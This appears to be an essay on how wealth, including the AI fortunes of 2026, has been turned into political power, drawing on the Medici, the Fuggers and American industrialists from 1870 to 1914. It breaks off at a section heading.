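# Converting AI-Generated Wealth into Control of the State

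## How wealth becomes control of a state, and how large AI fortunes are

Wealthy people, families and companies have often gained power over their governments. Some lent money to rulers or paid for election campaigns. Others bought newspapers, hired soldiers or took office themselves. Historians and political scientists have long studied how private wealth becomes power over public decisions, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more urgent. AI companies have made a small number of people extremely rich within a few years. AI may also come to do work for which rich people have always needed others, such as persuading, administering and fighting, though how far it will do so is disputed.

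### Influence, control and the people in between

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. That covers both a lobbyist who talks a committee into changing one sentence of a tax bill and a general who has arrested the cabinet, so we need to distinguish influence from control of the state. Influence is the ability to shift some public decisions while others keep the final say. Control of the state is the ability to decide a broad range of public matters, including appointments and the use of force, without others being able to overrule it. A rich person who has influence but not control will therefore lose some disputes with officials.

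Most real cases lie well short of control, and it helps to separate four degrees of power:

- Access to officials: a minister takes the donor's calls and hears the donor's side, which may change nothing.
- Influence on particular rules: the donor obtains a tariff, a tax exemption or a licence, and the rest of policy goes on as before.
- Capture of an agency or policy area: the people who run, say, railway regulation reliably decide as the wealthy actor wishes, but a legislature, a court or a president could still override them.
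- Control of the state, as defined above.

One degree does not automatically lead to the next. A company can collect dozens of favourable rules and still have no say over who commands the army. (Researchers also speak of "state capture", which means buying the making of laws and rules through private benefits to officials, and which can stop a long way short of control.)

Converting wealth into control of a state nearly always requires the cooperation of intermediaries, such as legislators, officials, editors, canvassers and soldiers. Any of them can refuse, raise their price, talk to a journalist or change sides. Much of what has limited rich people in politics is their dependence on these intermediaries.

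The last term is rent, which in economics means income above what a competitive market would pay. Laws, licences and contracts often create it. An importer with the only licence to import sugar can charge more than he could with ten licensed rivals, and the extra income is his rent. Rents can build a fortune faster than ordinary trade does. They also give the licence holder a reason to go into politics, since the government can usually cancel the licence.

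### Seven channels and five questions

Money influences public decisions in several ways. A donor pays for campaign advertising and organising that help a favoured candidate win, or that frighten a sitting legislator who might otherwise vote against the donor's interests. A media owner picks a newspaper's editors or sets the rules that decide what users of a social platform see. Donors also fund the think tanks, academics and charities that officials turn to for advice. A company offers regulators jobs, information and constant contact until the agency serves the industry it is supposed to police. An employer pays guards or soldiers who answer to him before they answer to the state. A supplier makes itself so hard to replace that a government cannot leave it without great expense or delay, then uses that dependence to bargain. A rich person can also take office and use public authority directly.

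These channels look very different from one another, and so do a Renaissance bank and a developer of AI models. The same five questions make them comparable:

1. Where did the money come from?
2. What did it buy?
3. Whose cooperation did it need?
4. How much control resulted?
5. What stopped or reversed it?

The answer to the question about control should be one of the four degrees, and "access, and no more" is a good answer. The question about reversal matters because power that the next election can undo is much smaller than power that nobody can contest. Stead and Hobbs reserve "extreme" for concentrations of power that have become entrenched in that way.

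### Which came first, the money or the power

Wealth can help someone gain political power, but political power can also bring wealth. A minister can steer contracts to his own firm, and a government can hand a friend the licence that makes him a billionaire. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which concentrated wealth makes political influence easier to gain, and power over a government makes wealth easier to amass. The overview offers this as an argument about what advanced AI could bring and does not measure how strong either effect is. If both effects operate at all, we can learn almost nothing about which caused which from the fact that rich people tend to be powerful. A single event, such as a war, could also have raised the same person's wealth and standing together.

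Wealth can be called the cause of someone's power only if the fortune, or at least the part of it used to gain that power, existed first. The money should also be traceable to a particular intermediary who then took a specific action, such as casting a vote or signing an order. The hardest condition to show is that the intermediary would have acted differently without the money.

Suppose a donor spends $10 million to help a senator, who later votes for a bill the donor wants. The money may have changed her mind. She may instead have agreed all along, and the money helped her keep her seat by influencing voters. Or she may have already supported the bill and held a safe seat, so the money made no difference. The public record looks the same in all three cases. Better evidence comes from a change of position soon after a payment, letters and sworn testimony, or a comparison with someone equally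 rich who tried the same thing and failed.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember the Medici because the family came to dominate Florence, and far fewer remember the bankers who stayed out of politics or failed at it. Readers can learn a good deal from well-known cases about how wealth is turned into political power and what has stopped it, but they can't use them to estimate how likely a great fortune is to lead to power.

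### AI fortunes in late 2026

The world's billionaires held a record $19.7 trillion in 2026, according to the Swiss bank UBS (2026). Their number grew by 13% in a year to about 3,300 (Hong, 2026, *There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world*). AI makes up nearly 40% of what the bank calls "moonshot" fortunes.

The largest fortunes are hard to classify as AI wealth because they come from companies that do AI among other things. Forbes put Elon Musk's fortune at $890 billion on 1 December 2026, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). Most of it is stock in the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. It counts partly as AI wealth because SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, as buzb.uz's *Elon Musk Again the Richest Person in the World* (2026) noted. The same ranking put Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, at $244 billion and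 $225 billion, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at $218 billion. Jensen Huang had $133 billion. His company, Nvidia, took 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closer to a pure case. It went public on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 each and raising a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17, which left each of the seven founders with more than $20 billion, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. Estimates of the company's value ranged from $1.27 trillion at the close to over $2 trillion during the day. The closing price was only 13% below the opening price, so the two estimates probably use different share counts. Employees' options and other equity were worth more than $270 billion at the closing price, in a company of about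 5,300 people. Cameron also quotes an estimate that some 600 early employees now hold over $100 million each.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, traced the operating loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The net loss was $23.3 billion, though most of that is an accounting effect. Investors hold notes that they can convert into Anthropic shares. When the company's value rises, the notes become more valuable, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash.

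So the founders are wealthy because buyers of the shares expect large future profits, not because of profits already made. At the third quarter's pace Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year, and even the lower valuation is nearly nineteen times that. Buyers may be counting on rents, the extra profits a company can make if few rivals survive. There was little sign of rents in the autumn of 2026. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school whom Cameron interviewed, said the company must grow into "a valuation that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

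The company's own cash also has many claims on it. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but it had promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). These obligations would hardly constrain a political budget, because a billion dollars would make an AI company one of the biggest spenders in American politics and is less than 1% of that $146.6 billion.

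Personal AI fortunes are also mostly equity, so they rise and fall with share prices. Musk's fortune passed $1 trillion in June 2026 but had fallen below it by August, according to *Elon musk non è più trilionario, ma è ancora davanti a tutti* (Di Baldo, 2026). That autumn, a fall in technology shares cut the leading billionaires' wealth by $273 billion in about a month, according to *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026* (Martignoni, 2026). Huang then lost $44 billion in November alone, when Nvidia's shares fell by a quarter.

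Owners also cannot turn shares into cash all at once. Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of theirs on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). A founder who sells a very large block tends to push the price down, owes tax on the gain and gives up part of the company. Borrowing against the shares avoids some of these problems, but the founder may be forced to sell if the price drops.

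### A fortune against an election and a budget

For comparison with these sums, House and Senate candidates had spent about $3.2 billion on the 2026 elections by late October, according to USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) used federal filings to count another $3.69 billion spent on the same races by outside groups, which campaign independently of the candidates. The total of roughly $6.9 billion leaves out some party overheads, and a presidential year adds another race to pay for.

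The nearest firm measure of the federal budget is the deficit, the part of its spending that the government has to borrow. The deficit reached $2 trillion in the first eleven months of fiscal 2026, according to Congressional Budget Office figures reported in *Federal budget deficit reaches $2T in first 11 months* (Revell, 2026).

| Fortune | Multiple of the 2026 congressional campaigns ($6.9 billion) | Share of eleven months' federal deficit ($2 trillion) |
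| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, $890 billion | 129 | 45% |
| Larry Page, $244 billion | 35 | 12% |
| One Anthropic founder, $20 billion | 2.9 | 1% |

Musk's fortune is still 74 times election spending by a broader count. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the tracking firm AdImpact found over $12 billion of political advertising in the 2026 cycle.

The election column supports the fairly strong conclusion that a shortage of money is not what keeps the owner of a leading AI fortune from controlling Congress. Such a person could cover the spending of every candidate and outside group, on both sides, and remain about as rich as before. It hardly matters that the wealth is in shares, because selling a tenth of a $20 billion holding would raise $2 billion before tax. By comparison, the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups in 2026 gave at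 least $1.03 billion between them, by Semblen's count. The Tullock paradox is the old puzzle of why rich people spend so little on politics, given how much favourable policy is worth to them.

But the $6.9 billion that the campaigns spent is not a price at which someone could buy control of Congress. US law caps what a donor may give directly to a candidate, later advertisements move fewer voters than early ones, and a billionaire's involvement in a race can help the other side raise money. A fortune 129 times as large as the campaigns' spending therefore does not carry 129 times the influence, and it might carry little more than a fortune ten times as large as that spending.

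As the budget column shows, even Musk's $890 billion fortune is small next to the federal budget. The comparison also overstates his relative spending power, because he can spend his fortune only once, while a government collects taxes every year. The deficit for October 2026 alone was $409 billion, according to Rainey (2026), in *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*, so his fortune would cover a little over two such monthly deficits. It would cover total federal spending, roughly $7 trillion a year, for between six and seven weeks. No private person could replace the federal government as paymaster. Many national governments have far smaller budgets, though, and the same fortune would be much larger relative to those.

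Budget size is also a poor guide to where a state is vulnerable. An official who approves a licence or picks a supplier may run a tiny office and still make decisions worth billions. But a government can tax, prosecute and confiscate, which no fortune enables its owner to do, and a billionaire's shares are worth something only while the government's courts enforce his ownership of them.

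## The Medici and the Fuggers

The Medici of Florence and the Fuggers of Augsburg, in southern Germany, were two of the richest banking families of the Renaissance, and both made large loans to governments. The Medici came to rule Florence. The Fuggers helped pay for the election of a Habsburg emperor, and a century later their heirs were still trying to collect what the Habsburgs owed them. Both families had plenty of money, so comparing them helps show what else a family needed to rule.

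### The pope's bankers

Giovanni di Bicci de' Medici founded his bank in 1397. *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 1420 the bank had made a net profit of more than 150,000 gold florins, roughly fifteen times its starting capital, and that over half of this came from the papal court. Giovanni won the papal business partly by backing the rise of a cardinal, Baldassare Cossa, who became Pope John XXIII. A church council later deposed Cossa, but Weissen (2025) notes that the connection helped Giovanni do very profitable business with the Church hierarchy. The bank earned rent from its exclusive right to manage the pope's money, so the Medici fortune already depended on a ruler's favour before the family had any power in Florence.

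Florence's wars gave Giovanni's son Cosimo an opportunity to turn his wealth into political power. In the 1420s the city fought Milan and then Lucca with hired soldiers, and in three of those years it spent more than four times its earlier average on soldiers. Taxes and forced loans did not cover the cost, so the city also borrowed from rich volunteers at high interest. Cosimo and his brother Lorenzo supplied 28% of these voluntary loans between 1427 and 1434, and Cosimo lent at least three times as much as the next largest lender.

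At that point he was a very large creditor of the state and little more. In 1433 the state exiled him.

### A government drawn from bags

Florence chose its leading officials partly by lot. Nine men, the Signoria, headed the government for two months at a time, and two colleges of twelve and sixteen men served beside them for three and four months. That made 150 posts a year, which the city filled in three steps:

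1. Neighbourhoods and guilds submitted names, and a commission voted on which of these citizens were fit for office.
2. Officials put the approved names into bags, with separate bags for each office, district and group of guilds.
3. A notary drew names at random. He rejected anyone who owed taxes, was too young or had served too recently, and kept drawing until he found someone eligible.

The purpose was to stop any family from holding power for long. Until the late 1420s the draws seem to have been truly random.

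In 1433 this lottery produced a government that included friends of the Albizzi, one of the main families opposed to the Medici, and it banished Cosimo. He had already moved much of his money out of the city. A year later the draw favoured his allies. Rinaldo Albizzi told his supporters to bring armed men to a piazza and seize the city hall, but only some of them came, and several of those left. The Medici party went straight to the palace to protect the government, although Cosimo and Lorenzo were still in Venice. There was no fighting, and the government recalled Cosimo and exiled his enemies.

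Cosimo could not count on lucky draws every two months, so his regime kept the lottery but took control of the bags. After 1434 it appointed trusted men as *accoppiatori*, the officials who filled the bags, and let them choose by hand which of the approved names went in for the Signoria. If they chose only friends of the regime, the Signoria would be friendly whichever names the notary drew.

Cosimo therefore had little need to hold office himself. In his whole life he served three two-month terms as head of the Signoria, one year on the board that managed the city's borrowing, and a few minor commissions. Foreign princes nevertheless came to his house to settle their business with Florence. Petitioners who begged him to act typically received only the reply "Yes my son, I shall look into that."

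Belloc and colleagues found traces of the manipulation in the records of 34,546 draws between 1393 and 1479. Families that supported the Medici and families that opposed them held roughly equal shares of office until the end of the 1420s, after which the shares moved far apart. The researchers also tested for surnames drawn unusually often. After 1427, every such family whose allegiance they could establish was on the Medici side.

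Office did not become more concentrated overall. In the thirty years after 1426, about a fifth of these posts went to 145 families that had held none of them between 1393 and 1426. Many were rich taxpayers who had long wanted a place in government, and Cosimo gained their support by letting them in. Someone who only counted how many families shared power would have concluded that Florence was becoming slightly more open.

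Holding office also became more strongly associated with getting richer. Before the takeover, each extra term was associated with a rise of about one percentile in the city's ranking by real estate. A notary drew names for office at random, and when Belloc and colleagues used only the differences in terms served that came from luck in the draw, the effect on wealth disappeared. The rise per term was 2.85 percentiles for terms served between 1427 and 1456, and 4.54 for those served from 1457 to 1479. These later figures are weaker evidence that office caused the enrichment, because the draw was no longer random and the regime may have picked men who were already doing well, but accounting for their earlier wealth barely changed the results.

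Some of the money seems to have come from lending to the city. Before 1434 Florence paid Medici supporters and other lenders about the same interest, but in 1440 and 1441 it paid the supporters more. The comparison is rough, because the registers cover only 159 loans by 28 lenders, but it fits the party's position at the time. Cosimo's supporters were both lending to the city and running its borrowing, since they dominated the board in charge of it even after he had left. Belloc and colleagues estimate, again roughly, that the Medici machine diverted between 2.75% and 10.6% of the city's direct taxes.

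### Marriage and business ties

In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) tested whether Cosimo was simply richer than his rivals, using data on 215 families of the Florentine political elite. For 92 of these families, they could also map nine kinds of tie, including marriage, trade, partnership, personal loans and friendship, mostly from the historian Dale Kent's account of the two parties.

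Families in the Medici party were typically no richer than their opponents. The typical family on each side had about 21,000 florins, and the Strozzi, who opposed the Medici, had 296,000 florins to the Medici's 200,000.

The parties did differ in how their families were connected. Padgett and Ansell used a measure based on "betweenness", which is how often a family lies on the shortest chain of connections between two others. A party scores close to 1 if nearly all its chains run through one family and close to 0 if they are spread across many families.

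| | Medici party | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median family wealth, 1427 (florins) | 20,874 | 21,053 |
| Centralisation of marriage ties | 0.362 | 0.184 |
| Centralisation of business ties and loans | 0.429 | 0.198 |

The Medici family was at the center of its party and connected its supporters. The Medici married into old, distinguished families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families close to home. These two groups looked down on or distrusted each other and seldom met, so they could hardly combine against the Medici. Most also had few other ties to the elite. The Medici's opponents had intermarried so much that they had many leaders of equal rank and no obvious chief. This largely explains why, in September 1434, Rinaldo's friends stood in the piazza consulting one another while Cosimo's went to the palace.

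Padgett and Ansell doubt that Cosimo planned any of this. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the families who regained power refused to marry those who had sided with the rebels, which isolated some respectable families. The Medici were the only major family connected to both these outcasts and the ruling group. When war taxes later drove newer families to look for a protector, the Medici were almost the only patricians free to help them.

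The study's sample of 92 families over-represents active partisans, and Kent identified the Medici's supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici. That method would tend to pick out people with direct ties to the family, so it may exaggerate how closely the network resembled a wheel. But these weaknesses don't easily explain why other rich families failed. The Strozzi had more money than the Medici and lost. The Alberti had been the pope's main bankers before the Medici, but their enemies drove them out of Florence.

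Money still mattered, because it paid for Cosimo's loans and favours. Several of his opponents were about as rich, but much of their wealth was harder to turn into cash. He could lend when the city badly needed money, and through his network the resulting gratitude brought him votes, offices and men at the palace door.

### From a failing bank to a dukedom

The bank declined while the family was at the height of its power. Cosimo died in 1464, and none of his heirs had his talent for business. The Bruges branch, whose manager had lent heavily to the Duke of Burgundy, closed in 1478. exl.pages.dev's *Medici Bank* puts the loss, including the debts of the former London branch, at more than 70,000 florins, nearly half of what the whole bank had earned in its first 23 years. Also in 1478, the Pazzi, a rival banking family, joined a plot to murder Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo.

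Belloc and colleagues think the regime depended on the bank for the cash behind its loans and patronage. That is plausible, but the connection seems to have been looser, since the family kept control of Florence for sixteen years after the Bruges disaster. Once its friends filled the offices, the family could reward people with posts, tax favours and good interest rates at public expense.

The end came in 1494, when a French army marched into Italy and Lorenzo's son Piero gave up key fortresses to the French king. The Florentines expelled the family, and the bank failed. The Medici returned with Spanish troops in 1512, lost the city again in 1527, and recovered it in 1530 after the army of Emperor Charles V had besieged it into surrender. Two years later Alessandro de' Medici became duke, with the backing of the emperor and of Pope Clement VII, who was himself a Medici. So Cosimo's bank helped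 to win the family a republic it could manage from behind the scenes, but the hereditary throne came from someone else's soldiers. (Some Italian mercenary captains took cities with their own.)

Cosimo's rule after 1434 comes close to control of the state on the scale set out earlier. He could largely decide who governed, but he still needed the cooperation of a few hundred families, much more than the later dukes did. Piero's expulsion showed how quickly those families could withdraw that cooperation.

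### The election of 1519

Charles V owed his crown partly to bankers. Jakob Fugger, the head of the Augsburg firm, increased his share of its capital from 15,552 guilders in 1494 to 80,999 in 1511, according to *Just how rich was Jakob Fugger really?*, on the family's website. Much of the firm's growth came from mines. It lent 500,000 guilders to Archduke Sigismund of Tyrol, a Habsburg, in return for silver from the mines at Schwaz on favourable terms, according to *‘Sponsored by Fugger’*. This was good security because the lender took the metal and did not have to wait for a treasury to pay him. Fugger later added copper mines in the Carpathians and eventually built a monopoly, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 809,825 Guilders of Jacob Fugger*.

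When Emperor Maximilian died in January 1519, seven German princes, known as electors, had the right to choose his successor. His grandson Charles, the king of Spain, wanted the title, and so did Francis I of France and Henry VIII of England. The electors wanted money from all of them. Charles's campaign cost about 852,000 guilders. Fugger lent 544,000 of that, or 64%. The Welsers, another Augsburg firm, lent about 143,000 (17%), and Italian bankers lent the remaining 165,000 (19%). Fugger's loan was nearly three times his firm's trading capital in 1511, although the firm had grown a good deal since then.

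Fugger's reputation may have mattered as much as his cash, because the electors would not sell their votes for promises that Charles might be unable to keep. *Charles V and the Fugger family* attributes the victory to bribery, propaganda and a quiet threat of force, and judges that neither rival could have matched the sum. The payments can be traced to men who then voted for Charles, which is better evidence than we have in most cases. It is much harder to tell whether they would still have elected a powerful Habsburg with troops nearby if he had offered less.

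In return for their support, the Fuggers received honours, revenues and protection. Jakob became a nobleman in 1511 and an imperial count in 1514, according to the family's chronology, *history of the fugger family since 1367*. Charles later leased the firm the income of Spain's knightly orders, whose lands included the mercury mine at Almadén. The biography *Jakob Fugger* reports that Fugger's adviser, Konrad Peutinger, drafted trade laws that Maximilian signed. In the 1520s the authorities in Nuremberg took Fugger to court over his copper monopoly, and Charles had the case stopped. This influence on particular rules was very profitable, but it did not allow Fugger to choose Charles's ministers or decide his wars.

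### A creditor with no one to enforce the debt

Fugger was strongest just before the vote. Afterwards the electors could not easily take the crown back, and Charles had already spent the money. In 1523 Fugger wrote to remind the emperor that he could hardly have won the crown without him, and asked for repayment with interest. The letter was bold, but Fugger had to ask because he could not sue like an ordinary creditor when his debtor headed the empire's courts. Cosimo had faced the same danger in 1433 and escaped it by gaining control over who sat in the government that owed him money.

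A banker could still refuse the next loan. *‘Sponsored by Fugger’* argues that growing debts made rulers more dependent and narrowed their choices in war and politics, which must be partly right, because Charles was always short of money. But he could turn to other bankers, and provincial assemblies sometimes paid off a ruler's debts or guaranteed new ones. Large unpaid loans also tied the Fuggers to the Habsburgs, since a bankrupt emperor would repay nobody. (A company whose service a government uses every day may be better placed, because it can threaten to withdraw something the government still needs.)

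In 1557 Charles's son, Philip II of Spain, stopped paying his bankers and converted their short-term loans into long-term bonds at lower interest. The Fuggers kept lending, partly to protect what he already owed them, and the Spanish crown suspended payments several more times. The family's trading firm closed in the middle of the seventeenth century with large Habsburg debts still unpaid, though the Fuggers kept their estates and titles.

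## American industrial fortunes, 1870 to 1914

Unlike the Fuggers, whose loans rulers could refuse to repay, American industrialists after the Civil War mostly wanted government to give them land for railways, impose tariffs on foreign goods, and spare them antitrust suits and regulated freight rates. Many paid legislators or campaigns to get these things. Between 1907 and 1913 reformers closed off several ways of doing this, though most of the fortunes survived.

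### Shares for congressmen

Congress gave the Union Pacific railway land and a loan to build west from Omaha. In case the money ran short, it also let the company issue its own bonds, whose holders would have a claim on the railway ahead of the government's. The men who ran the railway pocketed this extra borrowing by taking over a construction company, Crédit Mobilier of America, and having the railway hire it at prices they set themselves. One contract, in August 1867, covered 667 miles of track for $47 million. The profits went to Crédit Mobilier's shareholders, who included all the large shareholders of the railway.

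Oakes Ames, a congressman from Massachusetts, had signed that contract, and he feared that Congress would investigate it or regulate the railway's rates. In December 1867 he began offering Crédit Mobilier shares to other members at face value, though the owners thought they were worth at least double. He explained his purpose in a letter: "we want more friends in this Congress." The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* (1873) found that James Garfield, the future president, agreed to take ten shares and paid nothing. Dividends covered the price within six months, and Ames gave him a cheque for the $329 left over.

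These friends cost the company little. It put 343 shares in Ames's hands, with a face value of $34,300. Even if the shares were worth four times that, as some holders believed by February, the discount was about $103,000, or 0.2% of the contract. The shares may have bought very little, in which case the small discount is not an example of the Tullock paradox. The committee could not find that the members it cleared, including Garfield, had changed their official conduct, and Ames had mostly picked men who already supported the railway. He wanted them to be more watchful on its behalf. As the committee noted, a member with shares could do more by influencing his colleagues than by casting one silent vote, and that kind of help seldom leaves a record.

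The committee recommended expelling Ames and James Brooks of New York. Brooks sat on the railway's board to protect the government's interests, but he held 150 Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. The House censured both men instead, according to American Heritage's *Ultimate Congressional Scandal*.

### Why state legislatures were the weak point

The committee also wrote that in many state legislatures the influence of large corporations was "often controlling". Those legislatures mattered in Washington because, until 1913, they elected the country's senators. An act of 1866 set out the procedure:

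1. The two chambers of the legislature voted separately.
2. They met the next day to compare results. A man with a majority in both chambers won.
3. Otherwise the members voted together, at least once a day, until someone had a majority or the session ended.

A Senate candidate needed the votes of a few dozen state legislators, and he could see from the daily roll calls whose votes he still lacked. The legislators were part-time politicians who earned a few dollars a day. Schiller and Stewart (2013), in *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment*, gathered the records of 752 Senate elections between 1871 and 1913. More than two-thirds of the roughly 106,000 legislators who served in those years stayed for a single term, typically of two years. A legislator about to leave politics had less to lose by taking a bribe.

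The turnover also made it hard for a buyer to keep control of a legislature. A senator who wanted a second term faced mostly new legislators six years later, whereas Cosimo de' Medici could control for decades which names went into the bags from which Florence drew its officials. Party loyalty limited buyers too. In 98% of the elections, the winner came from the party that controlled the legislature, so money could usually affect only which member of that party became senator.

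### William Clark's seat

William A. Clark, a copper magnate in Montana, had wanted to be a senator since the late 1880s. Marcus Daly, who ran the rival Anaconda company, was determined to stop him. According to *An Unjust Legacy* (Pitts, 2006), a thesis that defends Clark, both men had newspapers on their side, and together they spent millions of dollars on politics in twelve years. Pitts thinks men like Clark sought office mainly for prestige.

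On 10 January 1899, the day the legislature was due to start voting, a member named Fred Whiteside produced $30,000 in cash and announced that Clark's agents had given it to him as bribes. A grand jury heard 44 witnesses and indicted nobody. The state senate expelled Whiteside by 14 votes to 10. On 28 January the legislature elected Clark with 54 votes, up from one at the start of the session.

Daly's allies took the case to the US Senate, where a committee heard 105 witnesses. Apart from Whiteside's cash, much of what the committee found suspicious looked like ordinary business. Clark had bought timber and sawmills from one legislator. Two weeks after the election, he had written a letter directing that another be given $5,000. The committee held a state senator named Hobson mainly responsible for the Republican votes for Clark, a Democrat, and noted that Hobson had paid off $20,000 of debt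 that year. Clark's explanations, preserved in the Congressional Record (1900), were that the timber was a good purchase, the $5,000 was a gift to an old friend who had expected nothing, and $20,000 was a normal debt for a man as rich as Hobson.

Estimates of Clark's total spending vary. Lawyers arguing against Clark told the committee that he and his agents had paid legislators more than $300,000 and offered others about $175,000. Later writers repeat Christopher Connolly's figure of $431,000 for 47 votes, or about $9,200 each, but Connolly supported Daly. Montana law limited a candidate's spending to $1,000, but Schiller and Stewart cite reports that Clark and another wealthy mine owner, W. G. Conrad, together spent over $1 million on the contest.

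Clark complained, with some justification, that the committee had admitted hearsay and that a rival tycoon was behind the prosecution. But persuasion alone can hardly explain how he gained 53 votes in under three weeks, and he admitted the $5,000. Bribery seems very likely, though none of the totals is reliable.

In April 1900 the committee recommended declaring the election void. Clark resigned on 15 May, before the Senate could vote. His friends had meanwhile tricked the governor into leaving Montana, as Verdigris Project's *Butte, America's Story Episode 290* recounts, and the lieutenant governor appointed Clark to the seat he had given up. Clark never took his seat under that appointment. But Daly died in November, and in January 1901 a new legislature elected Clark to a full term, this time without charges of bribery. After all his spending, he held one of the Senate's ninety votes until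 1907.

### Hanna's levy

In 1896 Mark Hanna, an Ohio businessman, ran the presidential campaign of the Republican William McKinley against William Jennings Bryan, who wanted to regulate the trusts (the giant companies that dominated whole industries) and to expand the money supply by coining silver. Bankers feared that coining silver would let borrowers repay them in dollars that were worth less. Hanna used that fear to raise money, asking banks for a quarter of one percent of their capital and large companies for sums based on their stake in the result. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, reportedly gave $250,000, according to Teaching Cleveland.

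Hanna raised at least $3.5 million for the 1896 election, while the Democrats had just over $400,000, according to *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy* (Baker, Frydman and Hilt, 2020). Other estimates run as high as $16 million, the figure in Macmillan's *Political Realignment in the Election of 1896*. As a share of the economy, even $3.5 million equals $4.2 billion in 2016, more than the roughly $2.65 billion that everyone involved in that year's presidential race spent.

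McKinley had more than eight times Bryan's money and won 51% of the vote to Bryan's 46%. The money may have decided the result, but McKinley might have won anyway because a severe depression had begun under a Democratic president.

The donors benefited from McKinley's presidency. More than 2,600 firms disappeared in mergers between 1898 and 1902, and his government never used the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 against any of these mergers. His attorneys general blamed an 1895 Supreme Court ruling that seemed to put manufacturing mergers beyond the Act's reach. Baker and colleagues reply that a government that wanted to stop the mergers would at least have tested the ruling with a stronger case. Antitrust under McKinley was probably the closest that any owners of these fortunes came to capturing a whole area of federal policy. McKinley was already friendly to business, so the donors did not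 need to change his mind. They had helped to elect him, and the arrangement ended with his presidency.

### What a change of president cost the trusts

New York's insurance companies accidentally helped make Theodore Roosevelt president. As governor of New York, he had refused to reappoint their regulator, a man from the Republican party machine. The companies asked the party's boss in the state to get rid of Roosevelt. He was too popular to deny a second term, so the party got him out of the governorship by making him McKinley's vice president. He became president when an anarchist fatally shot McKinley in September 1901.

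Baker and colleagues used the shooting of President McKinley to measure how much the president's attitude to antitrust affected share prices. Congress, the courts and the attorney general stayed the same, so a change in prices should mostly reflect the change of president. Shares on the New York Stock Exchange fell by an average of 6.2%, and firms that had recently merged lost a further 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Most of the losses disappeared when McKinley's doctors predicted a full recovery, and prices fell again a week after the shooting, when the public learned that he was dying. This pattern suggests that a general fear of unrest does not fully explain the average fall. The Cato Institute's summary of the study, *Political Discretion and Antitrust Policy*, reports that firms that stood to gain from stricter enforcement fell by 2 to 3 percentage points less than others.

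The merged companies of 1898 to 1902 had a total capitalisation of more than $6 billion. 1.5% of that is $90 million, over 25 times Hanna's $3.5 million. The real loss was smaller, because many of these shares traded far below face value, but even a third of $90 million would be far more than the donors had paid.

Investors had judged Roosevelt correctly. In 1902 his government sued to undo a railway merger that the banker J. P. Morgan had arranged, and the firms that had suffered most from the news about McKinley's health did badly again. Company accounts up to 1905, which are noisier evidence, suggest that profits at the most exposed firms fell relative to other firms' profits by about 17% of the average 1900 profit rate. All this happened under an existing law. Roosevelt repeatedly asked Congress for new antitrust legislation but got little.

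### The backlash, 1902 to 1913

Journalists stirred up much of the public anger. From 1902, Ida Tarbell described in *McClure's Magazine* how Standard Oil had used secret railway discounts to crush its competitors. In 1906, David Graham Phillips's *The Treason of the Senate* attacked senators as servants of big business, and Connolly began retelling the Clark affair in *McClure's*.

In 1905 a committee of the New York legislature investigated the life insurance companies. A lawyer named Charles Evans Hughes questioned the witnesses. An executive of New York Life admitted that the company had given about $48,000 to Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. The money came from premiums, so Democratic policyholders had helped pay for a Republican victory. This grievance was simpler than any about trusts, and it touched millions of families. New Yorkers elected Hughes governor the following year.

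Congress responded with the Tillman Act of 1907, which banned corporations from contributing money to federal campaigns. Its sponsor, Senator Benjamin Tillman of South Carolina, said that Americans saw their representatives as "instrumentalities and agents of corporations". The Act's enforcement provisions were weak, and companies went on lending campaigns office space and typewriters and giving them free travel, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Rich individuals could still give as much as they liked. (The ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates is still law.)

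In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which split into 34 companies. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the old company and received the same share of each new one. Their share prices soon rose, so a ruling that weakened Standard Oil's control of its market left Rockefeller richer than before.

Taxes could reduce industrial fortunes, but the Supreme Court had struck down a federal income tax in 1895. In 1909 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment to allow one, with support from conservatives who expected too few states to ratify it. Enough states did, and the amendment took effect in February 1913. The first income tax rates under it ranged from 1% to 7%.

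Direct election of senators followed that spring with the Seventeenth Amendment. The House had approved the idea several times since 1893, but it had died in the Senate. Once Congress passed the amendment, the states ratified it in less than eleven months. The vote was unanimous in 52 of the 72 state chambers that approved it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Seventeenth Amendment* (2006). Many legislators had already lost the power to choose senators in practice, which may explain why they gave it up so readily. By then, according to the Heritage Foundation, most states let voters choose party nominees for the Senate or instruct the legislature whom to elect.

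### Did direct election reduce the power of money?

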